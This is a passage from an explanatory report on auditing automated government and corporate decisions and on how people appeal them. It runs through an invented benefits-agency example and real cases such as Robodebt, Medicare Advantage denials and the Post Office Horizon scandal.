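where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from tampering. Each element depends on a separate condition, which they call action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

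Suppose the agency's policy is to ask claimants for an explanation before refusing them based on a wage record more than 60 days old. The table shows an invented record for the claimant who had left her job.

| Element | Entry for claim 48213 | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Refused on 14 March 2026 at 09:42 under earnings rule version 7, which sets a limit of $400 a week. Wage record: $520 a week, last updated 30 November 2025. Claim form: job ended 19 December 2025. | The auditor knows that the system refused a claim but cannot reconstruct the grounds. |
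| Context (c) | The first run stopped because the form and the wage record conflicted. The system ran the claim again using only the wage record. No official saw it. | The refusal looks routine, and the auditor never learns that the system ignored a conflict. |
| Compliance (ν) | Age of wage record: 104 days. Enquiries sent to claimant: none. | The auditor cannot decide whether the agency followed its policy. |
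| Responsibility (r) | Claims system, vendor release 3.2; retry setting approved by the claims operations manager; benefits agency. | The auditor can see which program issued the refusal but not who allowed it to ignore the form. |
| Integrity (σ) | Entry chained to the previous one and digitally signed at 09:42. | Someone could have added a fictitious enquiry after the claimant complained. |

With all five entries, the auditor can conclude that the refusal broke the agency's policy, that it followed an automatic retry, and that a particular manager had approved the setting. The signature is good evidence that nobody changed the entry later.

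A large log can still lack information an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that a log records and the share of necessary details it keeps for each action. If the benefits agency logged every refusal but kept only two of the five details needed to reconstruct each one, its log would score 100% for coverage and 40% for detail.

A single missing field can prevent an auditor from checking whether a system followed a policy. If the agency didn't store the date on which each wage record was last updated, no auditor could tell from the log whether it had followed the 60-day policy in any of its 20,000 refusals. Nian and colleagues prove that compliance is undecidable when a policy depends on a field that appears nowhere in the relevant records, however many other events the system has logged. An auditor should report such a case as undecidable rather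 than as a pass.

The integrity condition supports the other four. Nian and colleagues grade it from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its hash. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it. Signing a log afterwards protects it only against changes made after the signing.

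Their method is seriously limited as a way to judge whether a decision was right, because it covers only policies that a machine can check, such as one requiring an enquiry before a refusal. If the claimant's wage record had been 50 days old, the same refusal would have complied with the policy and still been wrong. The method can't check a policy such as "refuse only on sufficient evidence".

Keeping good records seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a tool that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect, checks them against a policy and writes signed, chained records. It delayed each action by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But it recorded the immediate actor more reliably than the chain of agents and people behind that actor, which a court would often need most.

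Nian and colleagues' evidence that existing agents are hard to audit is weaker. Their automated scan of six well-known open-source projects produced 617 security findings, but only 134 were in the highest confidence group, and a security flaw is at best an indirect sign of poor records. When they scanned another platform with a later version of the same tool, it classed 615 of its 680 initial findings as probable false alarms. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a working system.

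They also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes. After they removed all the agents' names, the method correctly attributed between 21% and 25% of the output, compared with no more than about 4% for other methods. An auditor who could identify the author of only a quarter of the text would still struggle to hold anyone responsible.

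### Can an agency prove that it used one rule for everyone?

Signed logs protect a record, but someone still has to read it. Agencies also sometimes have reasons not to publish their rules. If a benefits agency revealed exactly which patterns trigger a fraud investigation, dishonest claimants could avoid them. But claimants who can't see the rule have to trust that the agency applied the same one to everybody.

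In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that cryptography can replace some of this trust. Their goal is "procedural regularity", meaning that the agency applied the same procedure to each person and didn't design it to disadvantage anyone in particular. Their method uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the agency can publish it without revealing the contents but can't change them afterwards. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it.

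At the benefits agency, the method could work like this:

1. Before it considers any claims, the agency settles its rule, f. It combines the rule with a secret random number, k, to produce a commitment, C = commit(f, k), and publishes C. Outsiders cannot work out the rule from C, and the agency cannot later produce a different rule that matches it.
2. For each claim, the agency makes another commitment to the claimant's data, x, and gives her the random number for that commitment. She can then check that it contains the data in her file. The agency also tells her the result, y.
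3. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that y = f(x), where f is the rule sealed in C and x is the data sealed in her own commitment.
4. Anyone can check the proof with public software. If the agency applied a special rule to this claimant, it will not be able to produce a valid proof.
5. A court or auditor with the necessary powers can order the agency to reveal f and k. By recalculating C, they can confirm that they are reading the rule the agency used all along.

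For example, if f refuses anyone whose savings exceed a limit, the proof shows a refused claimant that her savings are above the sealed limit without revealing the limit. Claimants who compared their letters could still work out roughly where the limit lies, because each result shows whether that person's savings are above it.

The method also helps when a decision involves chance. An agency might choose claims for investigation at random, partly so that nobody can predict which will be chosen. But an official who dislikes the selection could rerun the program until it picks different people, and a computer can try thousands or millions of draws in minutes. Publishing the code wouldn't expose this. As Kroll notes in a blog post for the LSE, a later reviewer can't recreate the conditions in which a program made a random choice, and so can't confirm that the result was correct. To prevent such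 reruns, the agency can commit in advance to the source of its random numbers and let outsiders contribute to it, so that neither side controls the draw.

A valid proof does not show that the rule is good. Suppose the benefits agency's rule treats the last known wage as the current one. The agency applied this rule to everyone, so it could produce a valid proof for each of the 2,000 people it wrongly refused. The proof would also show only which data the agency used, not whether they were accurate, because the agency can commit to a wage record that is out of date.

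The agency could try to prove more than consistency. *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post by the same researchers, suggests that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for any input. For instance, an agency might build its system so that it can prove that changing a claimant's recorded ethnicity never changes the result. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. A rule that ignores ethnicity can still disadvantage one group if, say, its members change jobs more often and so have more outdated wage records.

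Kim is right about discrimination, but the method still has a narrower use. A claimant may reasonably suspect that an official has singled her out, and ordinary tests from outside can't rule that out. The method best suits decisions that require some secrecy. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court-ordered surveillance, where judges need to keep investigations secret but the public wants to know that officials are obeying the law. The agency has a case for secrecy when it selects claims for fraud checks, but not when it decides who is eligible, since claimants should be able to read the conditions for a benefit. Proofs also take far more computing than the calculation they verify, which is a serious problem for a large language model, though not for a calculation as simple as a savings limit.

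### The Model and System Dossier

In the United States, courts reviewing an agency's decision normally look at the administrative record, the documents the agency considered. Caputo thinks this record is inadequate when an AI system contributed to the decision, and proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to it. The dossier would cover any AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases, with less detail for less important systems.

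The benefits agency would have to describe what its system does and whether an official reviews all, some or none of its outputs. The agency would also document where the data came from, how accurate the system is for different groups, how it behaved when testers tried to make it fail, and how the agency plans to notice if it gets worse. The Dossier would also contain a log of changes, the names of the officials in charge, any restrictions the vendor imposes, and an account of how far the agency can reconstruct the reasons for individual decisions. Caputo asks for honesty about which explanations of the model are available and how far to trust them, but doesn't demand a full explanation.

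Caputo's proposal also covers updates, which can change a policy without anyone announcing it. Suppose the vendor installs a new version and the benefits agency's refusals rise from 20% of claims to 24%, adding 4,000 refusals a year under a rule whose wording hasn't changed. Caputo would treat an update as a "material model change" if it significantly changed the results, the factors behind them or the people affected, or replaced the system's basic structure. The agency would then have to revise the Dossier, give notice and explain what it expected to happen. If the update in effect amended the rule, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for amending rules.

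Claimants could challenge a refusal by pointing to gaps in the Dossier, such as a failure to test the system on people with several jobs. (Caputo would also have courts defer to agencies whose systems have passed proper audits.)

An obvious objection to the Dossier is that it adds paperwork. Caputo answers that an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the systems do. He accepts that his proposal fails if the cost doesn't stay down in this way. No agency has tried it, and many high-impact systems in the US inventory already lack required safeguard information, which gives little reason for optimism. The Dossier might do better because a court could enforce it, whereas an incomplete inventory entry has few consequences.

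### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor how the system is working. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits count as high-risk, so this requirement would apply to the benefits agency if it were in the EU.

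The developer and the agency must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This is a short time for review, since a claimant who appeals after eight months may find that the agency has lawfully deleted the log of her case. The Act is also vague about what the logs must contain. It lists details, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the match, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but it has no such list for benefits systems. An agency could therefore comply with the logging duty and still omit the date of the wage record.

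These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

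### Who audits, and what can they see?

An agency's own staff are usually the first to examine its system. They know how it works and can see its records without legal action, but they may miss the same problems as the colleagues who built it. Caputo therefore also wants audits by outside government bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the inspectors general within the agencies. He would add a central body to review the systems that affect people most. Most of these bodies would need more technical staff.

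Vendors and their customers can also hire private auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues count an outside checker as independent only if the organisation being audited neither pays the checker nor has authority over them. Taken literally, this would exclude most commercial auditors, since the company they audit usually pays them. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, which governments manage with professional rules and penalties instead of banning the fee. AI auditing has fewer established rules, so a buyer has more reason to ask who paid for a favourable report.

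An auditor's access to the system matters as much as who the auditor is. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. At the benefits agency, the auditor might invent pairs of claimants who differ only in where they live and check whether the system treats them alike. Such tests are useful because they need no cooperation from the vendor beyond access to the system. But a claim form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. And if the system treats two similar people differently, the test doesn't show whether someone wrote a special rule, the two fell on either side of a threshold, or the system is too sensitive to small differences.

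White-box access lets the auditor examine the code and data as well. Kroll and colleagues point out that it is strictly more powerful than black-box access, because the auditor can still run every black-box test and can also see which inputs are worth testing. If the code never uses the claimant's town, one test can replace thousands that differ only in town. Even with this access, an auditor can miss a fault that a hostile programmer has hidden well. Kroll and colleagues cite secret "back doors" in commercial security products that went unnoticed for years, although experts had examined the products closely. They also cite mathematician Henry Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has some given property of behaviour. Auditors can still check particular programs, especially ones designed for checking.

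Reading the code of a modern AI model is less informative, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers learned from data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to examine those numbers and the model's internal activity. They also ask for documentation of how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model. For the benefits agency, that documentation and the logs of real decisions are probably more useful than the code. The wage data went wrong in practice, and an auditor could study a sound program for months without discovering that.

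Vendors often resist such access by claiming that their products are trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and got no answer, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property rights in it. Caputo suggests that courts should make vendors disclose such information confidentially to the judge and, if necessary, to the claimant's experts. He also suggests that agencies write audit rights into their contracts. This is much easier, because an agency has more bargaining power before buying a system than after coming to depend on it.

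In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to that of its employees, and OpenAI committed to doing the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome outside scrutiny but point out that evaluators can look and warn but have no authority to stop anything.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

State auditors can examine the algorithms that public bodies use. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, published an audit of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. They included a program that matched number plates to car owners to send traffic fines, and the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicted where crimes were likely to happen.

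The auditors tested each of the nine algorithms against a framework they had published the year before, which covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and general computer controls such as who can log in and change things. Three met all the basic requirements. The problems with the other six included poor control over how the algorithms performed, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The police had not checked their crime predictions for bias. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what.

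The Court chose these algorithms to cover different kinds of work, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. The audit also dealt mainly with safeguards, and whether an algorithm met those requirements doesn't show how often it decided correctly. To measure that, the auditors would have had to sample cases and decide them again. But an audit of safeguards can catch problems before anyone complains, which is useful when few of the people affected would learn that an algorithm was involved, such as when one chooses which neighbourhoods get extra police patrols.

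For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court then surveyed 70 public organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, many of them still experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The figures are self-reported, so organisations that had lost track of their systems would have under-reported them. The results suggest that the Netherlands had a capable auditor and a public register but still lacked a reliable list of systems to audit.

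### New York's bias audits

New York City relies on private auditors to check some hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

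Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer that has a manager glance at the scores may conclude that it doesn't have to commission an audit. Some of the 391 employers probably used no such tool. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, and Wright and colleagues consider this a central defect in the law's design.

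The auditors had difficulties too. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience of the system. They said that the definitions were unclear, that auditors disagreed about what their job involved, and that the necessary data could be hard to get. Vendors and employers often hold different parts of that data. An auditor may also have to pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these difficulties are, but the difficulties are consistent with how few reports have been published.

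The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 information line to complain about such tools, and three-quarters of the calls failed to reach the right department.

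The 17 cases are only potential violations because the auditors didn't have the power to decide them. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. The small number of complaints is understandable, since applicants rarely learn why they were rejected or whether software played a part. A regulator that waits for them to complain will miss most violations.

### California registers the auditors

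California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" must be registered, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary further tier for organisations seeking official recognition as independent verifiers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the Assembly bill, told CBS News that the industry should not evaluate its own work (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

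A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law. The register therefore covers auditors whatever kind of company or AI system they examine. It would not cover someone who tests a model purely out of scientific interest.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the state's conditions for independent AI auditors. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the audited organisation for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, far longer than the EU's minimum for logs.

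The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. This is a fair concern for companies that work in many states, though the law lets auditors refer to existing international standards when they describe their procedures. OpenAI supported both bills. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider stronger measures, such as placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies.

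Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, although an audit may help a company reduce its legal liability. New York made audits compulsory but let employers decide whether the duty applied to them. California regulates auditors closely but mostly leaves it to other laws to require audits. One of these is Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, it requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots. If the benefits agency were in California, a private auditor checking its compliance with state law would have to register, but AB 1405 would not require the agency to hire one.

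## How can a person appeal an automated decision, and do appeals correct errors?

A claimant can usually challenge a refusal, though she can't order an audit of the system that made it. In the invented benefits agency, the system relied on wages from a job that the claimant had left in December. A letter from her old employer would probably prove that she had left. She may still have to go through several stages of appeal before anyone with the power to pay her reads the letter.

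### From the refusal letter to the courts

She first has to find out what happened. If the agency tells her only that her income is too high, she may think she misunderstood the rules. If it tells her that the system found wages of $520 a week from a named employer, she can see the mistake at once. She also needs to know how long she has to appeal, and that a machine made the decision, because some of her rights depend on that. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that US states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, explained them inadequately, or given too little information about how to appeal.

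The next stage is usually internal reconsideration, in which the agency reviews its own decision. In the UK, most people who are refused a benefit must request this, normally within a month, before they can appeal. An official who reads the employer's letter can correct the mistake without a hearing. If the agency only reruns the wage check, it will get the same answer. Some claimants then give up because they take the second refusal as final.

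A tribunal is the first body outside the agency to look at the case. In UK benefit appeals, the First-tier Tribunal makes its own findings of fact and can replace the agency's decision. The claimant therefore only has to show that she had no wages on the date of the refusal, not why the system went wrong. The tribunal may not take later changes into account, so someone who lost her job a week after the refusal would need to make a new claim.

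Above the First-tier Tribunal, judges deal mainly with law. An appeal to the Upper Tribunal needs permission and must concern a legal error. If the first tribunal believed the wage record instead of the employer's letter, the claimant could normally overturn that finding only by showing that no reasonable tribunal could have made it. The higher bodies are slower and harder to reach, but their rulings on the law bind the tribunals below them, while a First-tier decision creates no precedent.

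People who challenge a private company's decision often have far fewer stages of appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of posts and accounts. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions or never replied.

### Rights to contest, and what they leave out

When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that the provision doesn't specify how the review should work, and that guidance suggests the organisation that made the decision can review it.

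Article 22(3) of the GDPR may not cover a benefits claimant, because it applies to automated decisions that rest on a contract or on the person's consent. Statutes often authorise decisions about public benefits instead. The GDPR requires such a statute to contain suitable safeguards but doesn't list them, so the claimant's rights depend on her country's legislation.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "solely automated" fairly broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, it held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because another company issues the final decision.

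In Britain, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards also cover decisions that a statute authorises. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, and notes that it isn't retroactive. The agency refused the claimant on 14 March 2026, after the new rules took effect, so they would protect her if her case were in Britain.

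These safeguards would not guarantee her much. Article 22C sets no deadline for a reply, requires no independent reviewer and doesn't specify what the organisation must do if she is right. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, has a new section on the safeguards, but guidance can't add an independent appeal that Parliament left out.

All four safeguards also do not apply if the decision involved "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts. An agency could therefore avoid the safeguards by giving an official a meaningful part in the decision. Under parallel rules for law enforcement, the police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement, but the person concerned may never hear about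 either the decision or the reconsideration.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in one respect, because it applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output, even if an official signs it. But it gives the person only a right to an explanation, not a right to contest the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right.

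The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. A program that only applies rules written by people may not qualify as one, and the hypothetical agency's wage-matching rule could easily be such a program.

The right to an explanation formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Digital Omnibus did not change that date. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems such as this one to 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then, and a cautious lawyer would assume not.

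Some claimants may have to wait even longer. Under the amended text published on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A benefits agency that leaves an old system unchanged could therefore have almost four years from now before it must give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

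### What 600 successful appeals reveal

Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 people whom the agency refused appeal to a tribunal, and 600 win. Assume also that the tribunal is always right, so it allows every appeal by someone who qualified and dismisses all the others. The example already fixes the number of wrong refusals at 2,000, which gives these figures:

| | Appealed | Did not appeal | Total |
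|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Rightly refused | 400 | 17,600 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The success rate on appeal is 60%, but only 10% of refusals are wrong. The two rates differ because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Here 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appealed, compared with about 2% of those correctly refused. If the 1,000 appellants had been a random sample of everyone refused, only about 100 would have won.

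Appeals corrected 30% of the wrong refusals, but 1,400 people still did not receive money they were entitled to. Appeals corrected none of the 800 wrong grants, because people don't appeal decisions to pay them. In total, the tribunal corrected 600 of the system's 2,800 errors, or about 21%.

In practice, nobody would have the middle column of the table. An outsider who saw only the appeals would know that 600 refusals were wrong and 400 were right, but nothing about the other 19,000. The total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 600, if all of those were right, to 19,600, if all were wrong, which is an error rate between 3% and 98%. To narrow that range, someone has to re-examine cases that nobody appealed.

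Real tribunals make mistakes too. Suppose this one reaches the right answer in 90% of cases, whichever side deserves to win. If *w* appellants were wrongly refused, the number of wins is

0.9*w* + 0.1(1,000 − *w*) = 600

so *w* = 625. About 560 of the wins would be genuine corrections, and about 40 would be new mistakes in the claimants' favour. The possible number of wrong refusals would then run from 625 to 19,625. The tribunal's accuracy matters a good deal to the people in front of it, but it makes little difference to the uncertainty about everyone else.

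The success rate can also change even if the system stays the same. If better legal advice persuaded 300 people with hopeless cases not to appeal, the tribunal would allow 600 of 700 appeals, or 86%, and the agency would look much worse although its decisions hadn't changed.

### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

The same pattern appears on a far larger scale in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover older people and some disabled people. Their insurers require approval in advance, called prior authorization, for many treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, collects figures on how often the insurers refuse and what happens on appeal. The figures include all denials, whether by software or staff, so they show how appeals work in a large system but don't measure the software's accuracy.

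Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization determinations in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

That works out to roughly 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded, so appeals reversed about 9% of all denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. By the reasoning used for the benefits agency, the share of all denials that would have been overturned if appealed could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

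A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. Even so, the patient may have waited for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2024, because they cover only insurers with about 69% of enrolment and leave out urgent requests. Insurers also had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so nobody can work out what share of all denials they reversed.

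A high reversal rate on appeal doesn't establish a high error rate when few people appeal. Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm used in decisions about nursing care had a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. They also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, appeals had shown fewer than one denial in 500 to be wrong, and it was unknown how many of the rest were. The algorithm may still have been very bad. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions.

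The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal, KFF reports. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans and plans sold on the federal marketplace have no such automatic step, and their insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025, respectively. The plans also serve different people and cover different services, so comparing their reversal rates can't prove that automatic review has this effect. But it clearly helps people who are ill, because they don't have to start another appeal themselves.

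### Robodebt lost its appeals and carried on

People can win appeals against an automated system for years without stopping it. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared a person's annual income in tax office records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If the records didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

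Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. He truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The system divided his annual income of A$26,000 evenly across 26 fortnights, assigned him A$1,000 for each one, including those when he earned nothing, and calculated that the government had overpaid him.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that this kind of averaging could not establish a debt. He reached the same conclusion in several more cases that year. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a published ruling would have been available to others with similar debts. Decisions at Carney's level were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases.

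The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A class action and public pressure led to refunds that the individual tribunal wins had not achieved.

The government could accept each ruling and keep the method, and so could the invented agency. If each wrongful refusal kept $5,000 from a claimant, the agency would withhold $10 million through 2,000 refusals and repay $3 million after the 600 successful appeals. An agency that looked only at its budget would have little reason to repair the wage feed. The fault may also persist simply because the staff who handle lost appeals often don't maintain the system, and nobody may have asked them to look for patterns.

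### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, campaigners challenged the rules directly. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no income. Under regulations from 2022, people could apply only online, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases decided many claims. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

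The bank check could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The databases were also out of date, so they could show a job that no longer existed. Applicants also had to appeal online, which didn't help those who had struggled with the online application. Appeals about particular deposits, however many there were, would not have changed the definition of income.

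The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared parts of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Gaffley stresses that the ruling doesn't make automated decisions unlawful in themselves. The problem was that the process excluded people entitled to the grant.

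The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote. In South African law an appeal normally suspends the judgment, so even a ruling against the rules themselves may not help applicants for some time. The fall in the number of recipients doesn't measure the number of mistakes, because some former recipients may no longer have qualified.

### Who has to prove that the machine was wrong?

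An appeal is much harder to win if the person has to show that a computer malfunctioned. The benefits claimant does not have to do this because she has independent evidence that she left her job. British sub-postmasters accused of stealing from their branches often had no such evidence, because the only record of the missing money was in the computer.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches, largely based on shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. Bugs in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not exist.

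The law of evidence made this worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as ineffective and burdensome. Courts then applied an old presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In theory, a defendant only has to raise a real doubt, and the prosecution must then prove that the machine was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults, and a defendant who couldn't see them had little evidence to raise that doubt.

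Civil defendants had similar trouble. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself, and in 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts were wrong. He lost and became liable for the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants succeeded where he had failed. They sued together, shared the cost of lawyers and experts, and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 the judge found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, partly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. By January 2024, courts had overturned only about one conviction in ten. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute that May, because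 individual appeals would have taken many more years.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, but this did not itself change the law. Simply restoring the old requirement would cause problems, because prosecutors would have to prove that a phone was reliable each time they relied on a text message.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a compromise in 2020, in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*. The party relying on the computer would first disclose its known faults, its security record and how its operators manage changes. If those documents raised concerns, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. This seems right, because it puts the first duty on the side that has the documents and takes little effort when the system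 is well run.

Benefit appeals already have a better starting point. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords described a benefit claim as a cooperative investigation in which each side should supply the information it can reasonably get. For example, the claimant can say when she left her job, but only the agency can say when its wage data was last updated. Under Robodebt, the Australian government did nearly the opposite. It asked people for payslips from years earlier and, when they didn't produce them, relied on a method that could not prove a debt.

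### People harmed by someone else's agent

All these people at least received a demand or a refusal, but someone harmed by another person's AI agent may receive nothing. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the company running the agent can have a complete technical record of an action while the affected person has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to get it corrected.

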